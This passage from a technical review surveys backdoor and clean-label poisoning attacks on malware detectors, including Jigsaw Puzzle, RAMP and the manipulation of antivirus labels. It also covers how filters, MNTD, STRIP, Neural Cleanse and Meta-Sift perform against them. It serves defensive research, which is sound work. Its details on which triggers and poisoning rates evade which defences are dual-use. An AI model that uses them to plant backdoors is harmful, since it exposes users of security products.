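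The other two filters showed a similar trend. When the attacker poisoned files that resembled malware, HDBSCAN caught 64% to 77% of them with the MinPopulation and CountAbsSHAP triggers. It caught 27% to 44% with two of the stealthier triggers, the 95th-percentile trigger and the one that combines low influence with values that occur together. That is much more than the isolation forest caught with those two, perhaps because clustering responds to shared values even when they aren't rare. The comparison is incomplete because the paper doesn't report how much goodware HDBSCAN removed. In the 2020 test, it removed more than 30%.

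Spectral signatures caught 59% to 98% of the more exposed triggers and 1% to 10% of those two stealthier ones, while removing only 2% of the files. In the 2020 test, they removed 15% and did no better than chance. Standardising the features probably contributed to the improvement, although the choice of goodware and the dataset also differed. If so, part of the filter's poor reputation on malware comes from how people applied it.

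Utomo and colleagues changed feature vectors but did not build the programs. In practice, goodware that resembles malware may be harder to get into a training set, because antivirus products are presumably more likely to flag it. An attacker can scan candidates in advance, so a strict labelling rule like EMBER2024's would probably slow the attack but not stop it.

### Sparse features

Tian, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities*, traced the weakness to the large empty regions in malware feature spaces. A feature may allow any value from 0 to 65,535, but most EMBER features follow something like a power law, with nearly all files at the low end and a handful scattered above. Tian and colleagues measured this with the variation ratio,

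V = 1 − f/N,

where N is the number of files and f is the number in the most crowded part of the feature's range, after dividing the range into five equal parts. If 594,000 of 600,000 files fall into one part, V is 0.01, and the other four parts share 6,000 files. The training data puts little constraint on the model there, so a few poisoned files can settle what it learns. Yes/no Android features have no wide range of values, but most of them are absent from most apps, which has a similar effect.

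The attack built on this idea needed only 30 poisoned files in EMBER and 100 in a set of 220,000 Android apps. More than 99.9% of malware carrying the trigger got past neural networks. The attack was much less effective against LightGBM, a boosted-tree model, when the attacker had designed it on a neural network, which matters because boosted trees are common in malware detection.

An isolation forest with default settings found none of the 30 poisoned files in EMBER and discarded 6,839 goodware files. On the Android data, it found none of the 100 poisoned files and discarded 500 goodware files. Activation clustering found 2 of the 30 poisoned files in EMBER and discarded 39,343 goodware files.

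This seems surprising given the 2020 test, where the isolation forest caught rare values. The difference is probably due to the choice of features. Tian and colleagues don't mention narrowing the vector to the important features, and the forest also failed in 2020 without that step. Narrowing it might have worked on EMBER, where the trigger used much the same editable features as before. It probably wouldn't have worked on the Android data, because the trigger's features stayed outside the 100 most benign-leaning ones even after poisoning. That casts doubt on defences that assume a working trigger must use important features, including the 2024 cluster filter.

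Tian and colleagues proposed removing the empty regions before training:

1. Find the quartiles of each feature, Q1 and Q3, and pull in any value that lies more than three times the distance between them outside that range. If Q1 is 2 and Q3 is 5, a file with 65 writable sections gets the value 14.
2. Divide features that have a huge number of distinct values into 100 equal segments.
3. Merge any segment that holds too few files, with 8% as the best threshold, into the neighbouring segment with the more similar mix of malware and goodware.

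This made the attack much harder. Thirty poisoned files no longer had any effect, and 2,000 produced an attack success rate of about 59%. The false positive rate rose from 0.48% to 0.74%, or roughly 260 more false alarms per 100,000 harmless files.

Compression did less for the filters. On the compressed EMBER data, the isolation forest removed 1,862 of the 2,000 poisoned files, but it also removed 206,043 goodware files, or 69% of all the goodware, and the detector's accuracy fell to 88%. Random deletion on the same scale would have caught 69% of the poison, compared with the forest's 93%. On Android, where compression meant dropping features found in fewer than 1% of apps, the forest caught 53 of 300 poisoned apps, and 86% of triggered malware still evaded detection. Compression seems more useful for hardening the detector, and several repair methods also worked better after it.

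### The price of filtering clean data

Most training sets presumably contain no backdoor, so a vendor's filter will usually run on clean data, where every file it removes is a mistake. Filters with a fixed quota always remove files. Spectral signatures set to remove 15% would discard 45,000 of EMBER's 300,000 goodware files even if no one had attacked.

The two Combined runs of 2020 can reasonably substitute for clean data when judging the isolation forest and HDBSCAN, since the filters found so little poison in them. The isolation forest discarded 3.0% and 4.4% of the goodware in these runs, and HDBSCAN discarded 38% and 40%. For a company with 60 million training files, half of them harmless, discarding 3% of goodware would remove 900,000 programs in every round of retraining.

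Only 30 of the 600,000 files in the experiments by Tian and colleagues were poisoned, so the results show how losing harmless files affects a detector. Discarding 6,839 harmless files lowered accuracy from 99.288% to 99.275%. If all the extra errors were false alarms, that would be about 26 more per 100,000 harmless files, which most vendors could tolerate. Discarding 39,343 lowered accuracy to 98.855%, which could mean as many as 870 more false alarms per 100,000, on top of the unfiltered network's 480 or so.

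These averages probably understate the effect on some users. An isolation forest removes the files that are easiest to separate from the rest, and in a clean training set those are unusual but legitimate programs. People who use such programs would get most of the extra false alarms. None of these studies broke down the errors by type of program, so the size of this effect is unknown.

The discarded files are also a poor sign of an attack. According to the published counts for the neural network in 2020, the isolation forest flagged about 20,500 files when it caught all the poison and about 13,500 when it caught almost none. A vendor who sees 15,000 flagged files can't tell from the number whether there was an attack. Inspecting the files may not help much either, because clean-label poison consists of harmless programs, which an analyst will find among the flagged files with or without an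 attack.

### An experiment that would settle it

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) showed in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no filter can distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature without some knowledge of how the training data is structured. If 3,000 benign files share an unusual combination of header values, they could be poisoned or they could all come from one installer kit, and their feature values may be identical in either case. Every filter therefore depends on an assumption about how poison differs from goodware. Khaddaj and colleagues assumed that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data, and built a detection method with guarantees that depend on this assumption. It is unclear whether the assumption holds for malware, since a trigger made of common goodware values may be weaker than the traces of a popular compiler.

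The isolation forest relies on poison being rare and isolated, and the Combined trigger shows that this assumption can fail completely. Cluster scoring relies instead on a model trained on clean files fitting the poisoned clusters badly. In the 2024 tests, more poison entered the accepted clusters with the Combined trigger than with other triggers, but attack success still ended below 2%. This is the best evidence so far that poison with ordinary values can still be detected through its effect on a model. The tests did not include malware-similar goodware. This filter might catch such files more easily, because a clean model should already classify them poorly, but it might also flag the many legitimate programs that resemble malware.

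A decisive experiment would test every serious filter against the Combined and 95th-percentile triggers on both editions of EMBER, with the triggers placed either in random goodware or in goodware that resembles malware. The filters would be the isolation forest, HDBSCAN, cluster scoring, nested training, and spectral signatures computed on the representation learned by a network trained for the purpose. Each filter should discard the same number of files, say 2% of the goodware, with random deletion as a baseline. The researchers would then retrain the detector, report attack success and the false positive rate, and repeat the whole procedure on a training set with no poison.

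The experiment would also need decoys, which are groups of real programs that share a combination of feature values, with each group as large as the poisoned batch. A filter that flags the decoys as often as the poison is only finding unusual software. A filter that reliably ranks the poison above the decoys would show that poisoned files stand out even when their feature values are not unusual. The detectors are small enough that a university group could train the few hundred models needed.

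## Do defences hold against backdoors that protect one family or use few samples?

Researchers have tried only a few detection methods on family-selective backdoors, and those have failed. Yang and colleagues tested four against Jigsaw Puzzle, none of them designed for malware, and none could reliably tell poisoned from clean. *PBP*, which repairs the model instead of looking for poison, did better. No one appears to have published a test of filters built for malware, such as MDR or cluster scoring, against this kind of backdoor. Jigsaw Puzzle both protects a single family and uses very little poison, so it is also hard to tell what defeated the four methods.

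### How Jigsaw Puzzle protects a single family

Malware from one family usually shares code, so its feature vectors are similar. Yang and colleagues found that in all ten Android families they measured, two apps from the same family were closer together on average than two apps from different families. Jigsaw Puzzle searches for a trigger that completes this shared pattern without changing the verdict on other malware or on goodware, and a penalty on the number of features keeps the trigger small.

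The experiments used two thirds of a set of 149,534 Android apps to train a small neural network. The attacker poisoned 100 goodware apps, or 0.1% of the training set. Attack success on the protected family ranged from 74.2% to 97.9% and was above 90% for seven of the ten families. The same triggers hid between 8.7% and 66.3% of other malware. The clean detector had an F1 score of 0.926 and the poisoned ones scored 0.912 to 0.928, so an ordinary performance test would show almost no sign of the attack. Some of the families are small, and the result for Plankton is based on at most 34 apps.

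The explanation-guided backdoor needed far more poison than Jigsaw Puzzle on the same data. With 0.1% poison, it hid only 33.7% of triggered malware. It hid 89.1% with 4% poison and a trigger of 80 features. Protecting one family probably takes less poison because less of the model's behaviour has to change. But Jigsaw Puzzle also had 2,171 features to choose from that its researchers could add to real apps, compared with 309 for the explanation-guided attack.

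Adding correctly labelled malware from the protected family to the training set may not stop the attack. Yang and colleagues added about two thirds of the family's malware, without the trigger, and the attack still succeeded 88.1% to 99.6% of the time on the three families tested.

The attack also worked when the team built the triggers into real apps, although the inserted code added extra features. The backdoor stayed selective for six of the ten families. For the other four, it still hid at least 90% of the protected family, but it also hid much of the other malware until the team adjusted it.

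### Four tests on ordinary and selective backdoors

Yang and colleagues first planted an ordinary backdoor to check that the defences could work on this data. Its trigger was a set of 10 to 20 features typical of goodware, and the backdoor hid 99.98% of the malware that carried the trigger. They scored STRIP and MNTD by AUC, the same measure as the AUROC used to rank label audits, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

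**STRIP** checks single files submitted to a trained detector. It mixes the file's feature vector with those of 100 random clean files and measures the entropy of the detector's prediction for each mixture. Entropy is low when the detector is certain. It is 0.08 bits for a prediction that is 99% sure and 0.97 bits for one that is 60% sure. A strong trigger should keep entropy low by forcing the same verdict whatever the other file contains.

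Yang and colleagues found that STRIP's AUC was 0.801 on the ordinary backdoor and between 0.396 and 0.486 on Jigsaw Puzzle. Even on the ordinary backdoor, STRIP was of little practical use, because it missed 97% of the files with the trigger when the threshold was set to wrongly flag 3% of clean files.

The test on Jigsaw Puzzle was also harsher than necessary. It used 2,000 triggered files, but the three protected families have only 48, 142 and 210 apps, so most of the files must have come from outside the protected family, where the trigger often does nothing. Testing on the protected family alone would be more informative.

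**MNTD** (meta neural Trojan detection) classifies a whole model as clean or backdoored. The defender trains thousands of "shadow" models, half clean and half with random backdoors, and runs the same set of inputs through all of them. The defender then trains another classifier to recognise backdoored models from their outputs, and can also optimise the inputs, a step called query tuning. Yang and colleagues trained 4,608 shadow models, then tested the classifier on 256 clean and 256 backdoored detectors.

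| Defence | AUC, ordinary backdoor | AUC, Jigsaw Puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.801 | 0.396–0.486 |
| MNTD without query tuning | 0.836 | 0.508–0.557 |
| MNTD with query tuning | 0.960 | 0.518–0.545 |

MNTD also detected the explanation-guided backdoor, with an AUC of 0.862 on Android apps and 0.919 on boosted-tree detectors trained on EMBER. These results show that MNTD can find backdoors in malware detectors, so its failure on Jigsaw Puzzle is the most informative of the four failures.

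**Activation clustering** splits each class in two. The version that Yang and colleagues used flags a class if the smaller group holds less than 35% of the samples. It always flagged the malware class, which contained no poison, because that class split 4% to 96% in every run. The table shows how the goodware split.

| Protected family | Smaller group, clean model | Smaller group, poisoned model |
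|---|---|---|
| Mobisec | 43% | 30% |
| Leadbolt | 31% | 26% |
| Tencentprotect | 32% | 44% |

The method would flag the goodware in two of the three clean models and two of the three poisoned ones. Silhouette scores were 0.11 to 0.13 for both clean and poisoned models. This is unsurprising because 100 poisoned apps are about 0.1% of the goodware and could never make up most of either group.

**Neural Cleanse** searches for the smallest set of features that makes a model give the same verdict to nearly every file. A backdoor is a shortcut to one verdict, so the set for that verdict should be unusually small. For "benign", the set had 21 features in all three clean models and 20, 22 and 28 in the poisoned ones.

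Adding the 21 features got more than 99% of malware past an unpoisoned detector, which is worrying because it means the detector already had a shortcut to "benign". Some of those features may be impossible to add to a working app, but a defence that looks for shortcuts will find this one whether or not there is a backdoor.

Yang and colleagues report no results for activation clustering or Neural Cleanse on the ordinary backdoor, so these defences may have failed for reasons other than the backdoor's selectivity. Severi and colleagues found in 2024 that activation clustering also missed ordinary backdoors in network traffic, which suggests that it works poorly on security data in general.

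### Selectivity or too little poison

STRIP and Neural Cleanse both assume that the trigger works on almost any file. MNTD makes a similar assumption, because every backdoored shadow model used to train its classifier has such a trigger. Yang and colleagues list the mismatch between this assumption and their selective trigger first among the reasons their attack is stealthy. They add that a two-class malware detector gives a defender less information than one with many classes, and that STRIP suits images better than sparse yes/no features.

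The amount of poison is another possible explanation. The explanation-guided backdoors that MNTD detected used 4% poison, while the selective ones in the main test used 0.1% to 0.2%. In a further test, the attacker had only a tenth of the training data and the wrong type of model, and compensated by poisoning 0.5% to 1% of the training set. With query tuning, MNTD's AUC was 0.457 for Mobisec, 0.551 for Leadbolt and 0.660 for Tencentprotect, whose backdoor was the least selective of the three and hid about 56% of other malware. Several times more poison didn't make the backdoor easy to find, which suggests that selectivity is the main obstacle.

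A defender could scan for a selective backdoor one family at a time, but with MNTD, covering 400 families would require more than 920,000 backdoored shadow models, even if the defender reused the clean ones. Scanning only the 13 largest families, which contain 80% of the malware, would require about 30,000 but leave the small families unscanned. Yang and colleagues also point out that an attacker could split a family into smaller groups and give each its own trigger. Or the attacker could give up on old variants that antivirus products already recognise and protect only new ones, which the defender has no samples of.

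Their other idea is to remove features specific to one family, so that all malware looks more alike to the detector. A trigger that protects one family would then tend to protect others too. It is unknown how much this would weaken ordinary detection, and making a backdoor less selective doesn't necessarily make it detectable. Cussul already resembles other malware so closely that its trigger hid 66% of the other malware, yet the backdoor still evaded MNTD.

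### What very low poisoning rates do to filters

A clustering filter can't isolate a poisoned batch that is smaller than the smallest cluster it accepts. In the 2020 attack study, the minimum for HDBSCAN was 3,000 files, or 0.5% of the training set. Utomo and colleagues also used 0.5% in 2026. Both tests poisoned 1% of the training set, so the batch was large enough to form a cluster. At 0.1%, the batch in the 2020 study would contain 600 files, and HDBSCAN would treat them as noise or absorb them into a larger cluster. Isolating the 100 apps of Jigsaw Puzzle would require a minimum of 100 or less, but many small groups of ordinary programs, such as successive versions of one developer's app, would then qualify as clusters too.

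Cluster scoring rates each cluster by its average loss, so a few poisoned files can go unnoticed in a large cluster of ordinary ones. If 100 poisoned files with a loss of 1.2 end up in a cluster with 1,000 ordinary files whose loss is 0.2, the average rises only to 0.29, and the filter would probably accept the whole cluster.

Tran and colleagues' proof for spectral signatures requires a gap between the clean and poisoned averages that is almost impossible to reach when so few samples are poisoned. With as small a share of the goodware poisoned as in Jigsaw Puzzle, the gap must be about 74 standard deviations, compared with 17 when poison is 2% of the class. The filter may work with a smaller gap than the proof requires, but it is unlikely to work with one far smaller.

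An isolation forest should work better against attacks that use few samples, because it scores each file separately and the poisoned files are too few to form a cluster that would mask them. Voting also works best against small attacks.

A filter is also less useful when poisoned files are rare. Suppose it finds every poisoned file but wrongly flags 2% of 300,000 goodware files, or 6,000. If there are 6,000 poisoned files, half of the flagged files are poisoned. If there are 600, the share falls to 9%. With the 30 that Tian and colleagues needed, it is 0.5%, so an analyst would have to examine about 200 flagged files to find each poisoned one.

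### Small attacks need a familiar target

The 0.1% rate works best when the attacker's model resembles the detector. Yang and colleagues also designed triggers on a neural network and used them against a support vector machine (SVM). Their supplementary experiments used SecSVM, an SVM variant that spreads its weights more evenly so that no small set of features determines the classification. The table shows attack success on the protected family.

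| Detector | Poisoning rate | Mobisec | Leadbolt | Tencentprotect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.1% | 97.9% | 92.7% | 95.4% |
| SVM | 0.1% | 92.2% | 20.2% | 12.6% |
| SVM | 0.5% | 100% | 75.5% | 79.7% |
| SecSVM | 0.1% | 30.6% | 61.3% | 12.8% |
| SecSVM | 0.5% | 85.7% | 83.3% | 32.2% |
| SecSVM | 5% | 98.0% | 95.0% | 87.9% |

A vendor that keeps its type of model secret can therefore force many attackers to use more poison. At 0.5%, the batch grows to about 500 apps, roughly the minimum cluster size in the tests by Utomo and colleagues. At 5%, the attack on SecSVM was also no longer very selective, and the triggers hid 62% to 72% of other malware. But SecSVM's F1 score on this data was only 0.837 even without an attack.

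The attack was also less selective on Windows files. On BODMAS, a dataset of 134,435 Windows programs, the triggers hid 77% to 100% of the protected family but also 31% to 97% of other malware. Adjusting the attack for the four worst families reduced the share of other malware hidden to between 27% and 64%. These experiments changed only feature vectors, and one trigger covered 381 features, far more than anyone is likely to control in a real program. The threat to Windows detectors is therefore less certain than the threat to Android ones.

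### RAMP and natural resistance

Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RAMP*, strengthened a small amount of poison by altering harmless programs until the current detector rated them as suspicious, and then adding the trigger. The programs are still correctly labelled "benign", and in retraining the trigger becomes the easiest clue to that label. Utomo and colleagues got a similar effect by choosing goodware that already resembled malware. An attacker who uses RAMP doesn't have to find such programs, but does need to see the detector's scores before it is updated.

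The targets were MalConv and MalConvGCG, neural networks that read a file's raw bytes instead of a feature vector. Of the 32,000 training files, 320 (1%) were poisoned. On MalConv, attack success averaged 5.5% with the trigger alone and 65% to 73% with RAMP, depending on where in the file the changes were made. On MalConvGCG, it rose only from 9.6% to about 14%. The MalConv results had standard deviations of about 20 percentage points over five runs, so the paper's highlighted figure of more than 90% seems to describe a good run.

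The antivirus products on VirusTotal rarely flagged the altered programs. In samples of 100 files, only 1% had five or more flags, and the average was about half a flag per file. EMBER2024's rule discards files with one to four flags, but the low average implies that at least 48% of the files had none. Goodware that looks like malware to one detector can evidently still enter a training set labelled benign.

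Xin and colleagues tested three defences, and none worked well:

- STRIP missed every triggered file at a setting that wrongly rejected 5% of clean ones.
- Fine-pruning lowered attack success from 95.4% to 88.6% on MalConv and from 21.9% to 14.9% on MalConvGCG.
- Anti-backdoor learning isolated none of the 320 poisoned files on MalConv and eight on MalConvGCG.

With the third result, anti-backdoor learning has now been tested on malware, and it seriously damaged both models. MalConv's accuracy fell from 98.9% to 56.0%, and nearly all triggered malware still got through. MalConvGCG stopped all triggered malware, but its accuracy fell to 50% on a test set that was half goodware, so it must have labelled nearly every file malicious. The method assumes that a network learns poisoned files fastest. RAMP's poisoned files are hard to learn at first, so the method set aside ordinary files instead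 and trained the network to get them wrong.

RAMP's backdoor protects any malware with the trigger, so these results don't show whether the defences work against backdoors that protect only one family. None of the three defences was built for malware, either. Lo Muto (2025), in *Latent adversarial threats and defenses in deep learning-based malware detection*, got much better results from an adapted STRIP that varies a detector's internal representation of a file instead of the file itself. It missed about 1% of backdoored inputs and wrongly rejected 6.1% of clean ones. The backdoor in that test worked through the same internal representation, which probably made it easier for the adapted STRIP to detect.

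Results on images are also somewhat encouraging. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) describes a defence that trains on a selected part of the data. Attack success averaged below 5% in one CIFAR-10 test where the poisoned images made up 1% of the training set and all came from a single class. However, taking the poison from one class is different from making a trigger that works for only one family, and the poisoning rate was ten times that of Jigsaw Puzzle.

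Slaymish's *Malware Classifier Backdoor Attacks and Defenses* reports the most reassuring results. In 420 experiments with different poisoning rates, triggers and model designs, detectors that examine files without running them were surprisingly resistant to backdoors. RAMP's baseline is consistent with this, as a trigger of random bytes, used alone, succeeded only 5.5% of the time on MalConv at a 1% poisoning rate and 30.5% at 10%.

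But a detector that resists simple triggers may still be vulnerable to triggers optimised for it. Xin and colleagues also tried the trigger from an earlier attack, PBA, on MalConvGCG, the more resistant of their two models. At a 1% poisoning rate, the trigger succeeded 64.6% of the time without RAMP and more than 99% of the time with RAMP. Some of that success may not come from poisoning, because such a trigger might also fool a clean detector, and the team counted all triggered malware when measuring success. Natural resistance probably stops many careless attacks, but a vendor can't rely on it against an attacker who has studied the detector.

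### What a shared benchmark would need

These results are hard to compare because the studies use different data, detectors, triggers and defence settings. Yang and colleagues share the Jigsaw Puzzle code only on request, which makes it harder for others to include the attack in their tests.

A shared benchmark should vary selectivity and the amount of poison separately. It could test ordinary and family-selective triggers at poisoning rates of 0.03%, 0.1% and 1%, on Android and Windows data, with neural networks, boosted trees and linear models. Each protected family should have at least a few hundred samples, because in a family of only 34 apps, one app changes the result by about three percentage points. Some training sets should contain no poison, to measure false alarms.

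Teams that enter defences should have to fix their thresholds, minimum cluster sizes and choice of features in advance, using clean data and practice attacks on other families. This would be fairer to the defences than running them at settings chosen for images, and it would stop anyone from adjusting a filter after seeing the trigger.

MNTD is worth retesting under these rules, with family-selective backdoors among its shadow models. If it then detected selective backdoors in families it hadn't trained on, a lack of suitable examples would explain its earlier failure. If it still did no better than chance at a 1% poisoning rate, defenders would have good reason to focus on filtering or repair instead of inspecting finished models this way.

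## Can the defender obtain data known to be clean?

A security company can probably gather a few hundred files that it trusts, but some defences need tens of thousands. No published study seems to have measured what it would cost to verify that many files, or how many poisoned ones the people checking them would miss.

In 2020, Severi and colleagues assumed that the defender has a small clean reference set, because security companies often have their own trusted sources. The three filters they tested don't seem to use such a set. In 2024, Severi and colleagues dropped the assumption because checking security data takes experts, whereas a company can pay ordinary people online to check photographs or text. Both papers describe screening as expensive, so the disagreement is over whether the trusted files a company already holds are enough.

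Researchers who work on images mostly assume that the defender can obtain clean data. Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Selective Amnesia* that anyone who uses a model usually has clean test data to evaluate it with, and can check a public dataset against its published checksums. Abad and colleagues call it unrealistic to expect clean samples from the original training set, but their experiments assume a separate clean set, an assumption they describe as standard in the field.

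These arguments are weaker for malware. A matching checksum shows that nobody has changed a dataset since its release. If an attacker uploaded poisoned programs before the dataset's creators collected them, the checksum would still match. A vendor's test files may also come from the same feeds as its training files, and so contain the same poison.

### Harmless files can still be poisoned

An analyst who checks only whether programs are malicious would add clean-label poison to the reference set even if every verdict were right, because the poisoned samples are correctly labelled. To keep them out, the analyst would have to recognise the trigger, which may consist of a few ordinary header values.

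Expert analysis is therefore most useful against mislabelled malware. To guard against clean-label poison, a vendor could install programs directly from their publishers, which would exclude an attacker who can only upload files to public platforms. But the resulting set would contain little of the rare and custom software that detectors' training sets most often lack.

### How much clean data each defence needs

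| Defence | Clean data needed | Amount used in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures, SPECTRE, activation clustering | none | – |
| Isolation forest, HDBSCAN, nested training | none | – |
| Anti-backdoor learning, Deep Partition Aggregation | none | – |
| SCR | small set | 30 images per class |
| RPP | small set | about 100 samples |
| Selective Amnesia | small share | 0.1% to 10% of the training set |
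| PBP | small share | 1% to 10% of the training set |
| Cluster scoring | one full class, taken on trust | every file labelled malicious, plus the largest goodware cluster |

Image defences that use clean data typically assume the defender has a clean set about 5% the size of the training set, according to *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025). For EMBER's 600,000 labelled files, that would be 30,000 files. If checking each one took an hour, one analyst would need about 15 years.

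Cluster scoring, the filter from the 2024 paper, doesn't require the defender to verify any files. It instead assumes that the malware and the largest cluster of goodware are free of poison. Severi and colleagues say that this cluster usually holds at least half of the training set. The method therefore depends on more clean data than any other in the table.

### Selective Amnesia on botnet traffic

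To show why they wanted to avoid clean data, Severi and colleagues tested Selective Amnesia, a repair method that makes a neural network forget everything and then relearn only its proper task. It works in two steps:

1. Give each file in a small clean set a wrong label, and train the network on these files until its accuracy collapses. This should disrupt both normal classification and the backdoor.
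2. Train the network on clean files with correct labels until its accuracy recovers. These files don't contain the trigger, so the backdoor should not come back.

On three image datasets, Zhu and colleagues used clean data equal to 0.1% of the training set for the first step and 10% for the second. On another collection of backdoored models, they needed only 0.1% for recovery. The method removed the backdoors almost completely, and the models kept nearly all their accuracy.

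The defense did much worse on CTU-13, the botnet traffic data. With clean data equal to 1% of the training set, it didn't stop the attack. With 5%, attack success fell from about 0.65 to 0.30. With 10%, attack success fell further, but the attack still sometimes worked. If the training set was the same size as in the paper's other tests, these shares are roughly 1,400, 7,100 and 14,300 samples.

The 10% result is the most damaging because Zhu and colleagues used the same share to recover their image models. But the test covered only one neural network and one way of choosing the trigger's features. Severi and colleagues also had to rewrite the method for two classes. Random wrong labels across ten classes have no consistent pattern for the network to learn, but with two classes the only wrong label is the opposite one, so the network may start to learn the reversed task instead of forgetting.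 This difference, rather than a shortage of clean data, could explain some of the failure.

*PBP* got a better result on Android apps with only 1% clean data, though with a considerable loss of accuracy. The amount of clean data a defender needs evidently depends on the method and the attack, and a percentage may be the wrong way to express it. A vendor with 60 million training files might not need 100 times as many clean files as a vendor with 600,000, as long as the clean files cover enough kinds of software.

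### A few poisoned samples can ruin a reference set

*META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) added poisoned images to the reference sets of five defences to test whether a nearly clean set is good enough for a defender who can't verify every file.

| Defence | Reference set | Poisoned images added | Measure | Clean set → contaminated set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | 100 | 1 | poison recall | 99.95% → 3.1% |
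| MNTD | 1,000 | 10 | AUC | 0.999 → 0.628 |
| I-BAU | 1,000 | 8 | attack success after repair | 12.6% → 81.8% |
| Neural Cleanse, used for repair | 1,000 | 30 | attack success after repair | 18.8% → 62.7% |
| MW-Net | 100 | 20 | accuracy | 91.2% → 81.8% |

One poisoned image out of 100 made the frequency detector, which looks for traces of a trigger in an image's frequencies, perform worse than guessing. I-BAU and Neural Cleanse both reconstruct a likely trigger, add it to some of the clean images and train the model to ignore it. I-BAU adds the trigger to fewer images than Neural Cleanse does, and Zeng and colleagues believe this is why so little poison could defeat it. MW-Net, a method for training on wrong labels, tolerated much more poison.

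If a malware defender picks 1,000 goodware files at random from a training set like the one in the 2020 attack study, where about 2% of the goodware is poisoned, the sample would contain about 20 poisoned files. That is more than enough to defeat I-BAU. With as little poison as Jigsaw Puzzle uses, the sample would contain about one poisoned file. A random sample may therefore be clean enough for some defences against attacks that use this little poison, though nobody seems to have tried this on malware.

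Human inspection did not reliably produce clean data. Zeng and colleagues hired 48 people from three data-labelling companies and gave each 1,000 small photographs, 100 of which were poisoned. The inspectors caught about 92% of the poisoned images when only the label was wrong, and about 89% when the image also contained a trigger. They missed more than 86% when the label was correct and only the image had been changed. They also rejected about 9% of the clean images. If they rejected clean images at that rate in the correctly labelled attacks too, inspection would have reduced the poisoned share only from 10% to about 9.5%.

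### Sifting a clean set out of poisoned data

Zeng and colleagues' method, Meta-Sift, tries to find a small clean subset of the poisoned data. It assumes that a model trained on clean samples will fit poisoned ones badly, so it looks for the split of the data that maximizes this misfit.

Each sample i gets a weight vᵢ between 0 and 1, where a high weight means that the sample is probably clean. If ℓᵢ is the model's loss on that sample, training the model minimises

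Σ vᵢℓᵢ,

while the choice of weights maximises

Σ (1 − vᵢ)ℓᵢ.

The model thus learns mainly from samples with high weights, and the weights shift so that it does badly on the rest. Trying every possible split would take far too long, so a small second network learns to convert a sample's loss into a weight. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train the model once through the whole dataset with every weight set to 1.
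2. Go through the data again, updating the model and the weighting network in turn.
3. Repeat both steps with different random seeds to get several pairs of networks.
4. Crop, rotate, flip and blur each image at random, score the altered copies with the different pairs, and average the weights.
5. Keep the images with the highest average weights in each class.

The first 1,000 images that Meta-Sift chose from CIFAR-10 contained no poison under any of 12 attacks, including clean-label ones. Five older methods often did worse than random selection. One of them, which used the loss early in training, picked 4.5 times as much poison as random selection under a random label-flipping attack. When I-BAU used the sifted images as its reference set for repair, one attack succeeded 10.7% of the time, compared with 12.6% for a set known to be clean and 96.6% for a random one.

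Zeng and colleagues found that their method, Meta-Sift, could reliably extract a clean subset of about 5% of a dataset. Larger subsets sometimes contained poison, particularly from attacks that left the labels correct. The method assumes that most samples in each class are clean, a safe assumption for malware attacks. The team tried two ways of disguising poisoned images from Meta-Sift, but none were among the 1,000 images it selected. Abad and colleagues found that Meta-Sift was the only defence they tested that coped with ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs. It cut attack success to 1% or less and kept accuracy at roughly 66% to 80%.

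All of these tests used images. On malware, the central assumption may fail, because a clean model may already recognise poisoned goodware as benign. As with cluster scoring, Meta-Sift should work better if the attacker chose goodware that resembles malware. Cropping and blurring have no obvious equivalent for an EMBER vector. Since Meta-Sift favours samples that the model fits easily, the programs it selects would probably be typical, and a detector repaired with them might raise more false alarms on unusual software.

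### Antivirus verdicts are not verification

The easiest way to build a reference set is to accept every file that no antivirus product flags. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) gives several reasons to be careful with such labels. Antivirus products make a fair number of mistakes on new files, and more on harmless files that are compressed or encrypted. Some products also seem to change their verdicts to match others. Products may stop detecting old malware, so using only old files doesn't guarantee correct labels.

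An attacker can cause such errors deliberately. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Weaponizing Ground Truth* that small changes to a program can reverse antivirus verdicts while leaving the file almost the same to a machine-learning detector. They labelled a file benign only if all 13 antivirus engines they used passed it. For 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs, they produced altered versions that received the wrong label even under this rule. After training on many such versions, eight detectors misclassified the original programs 92% of the time on average, though their average F1 score hardly changed.

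The team then tested six defences: spectral signatures, sphere and slab filtering, Beatrix, loss-based filtering, SCAn and Deep Partition Aggregation. Attack success remained between 82% and 87%. The five filters each removed the most suspicious 5% of every class, a quota large enough to remove all the poison, which made up only 3.7% of the training set. The result for Deep Partition Aggregation is less surprising because the team split the data into only five parts. Even a unanimous vote could therefore withstand no more than two inserted files, and the attack used 100 for each target.

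The attack was less reliable on VirusTotal itself. Altered malware received far fewer malicious verdicts, but the count didn't consistently reach zero, so a rule that discards any flagged file would still exclude some of it. The team didn't test whether rescanning months later, as was done for EMBER2024, would correct the labels.

The changes also pushed harmless programs past common thresholds for labelling a file malicious, which undermines cluster scoring's assumption that the malware data is clean. Such poison causes false alarms rather than hiding malware, but it would be in the training data from the first round and could make the filter discard similar goodware. Yang, Wang and colleagues recommend keeping public uploads separate from trusted internal files, and checking files by hand or in a sandbox when antivirus verdicts conflict or suddenly change.

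### Measuring the cost of verification

Microsoft's *Project Ire* page calls full reverse engineering the gold standard for judging a file, but describes it as slow and expensive. Project Ire is an AI agent that tries to automate this work, and its results are the closest thing to a published error rate. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* reports that the agent judged 90% of files correctly on a set of Windows drivers, catching 83% of the malicious drivers and wrongly flagging 2% of the harmless ones.

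If 1% of the candidates for a reference set were malicious, the same error rates would leave about two malicious files in every 1,000 that the agent passed, which might be good enough for some defences. But SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that on about 4,000 hard files awaiting expert review, the agent caught only 26% of the malware and wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless files. About 89% of the files it flagged were malicious. These figures imply that nearly half of the files it passed were malware. AI agents have improved a great deal since then, so a current one would probably do better. Neither test included harmless files with a trigger.

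A useful experiment would start with several thousand candidate goodware files, obtained directly from publishers, from a vendor's internal collection and from public feeds. The researchers would secretly add mislabelled malware and clean-label poison, then ask analysts and AI agents to pick out a clean set. The human part could be modelled on *Humans vs. Machines in Malware Classification*, in which 110 people, 38 of them experts, classified unknown programs from sandbox reports.

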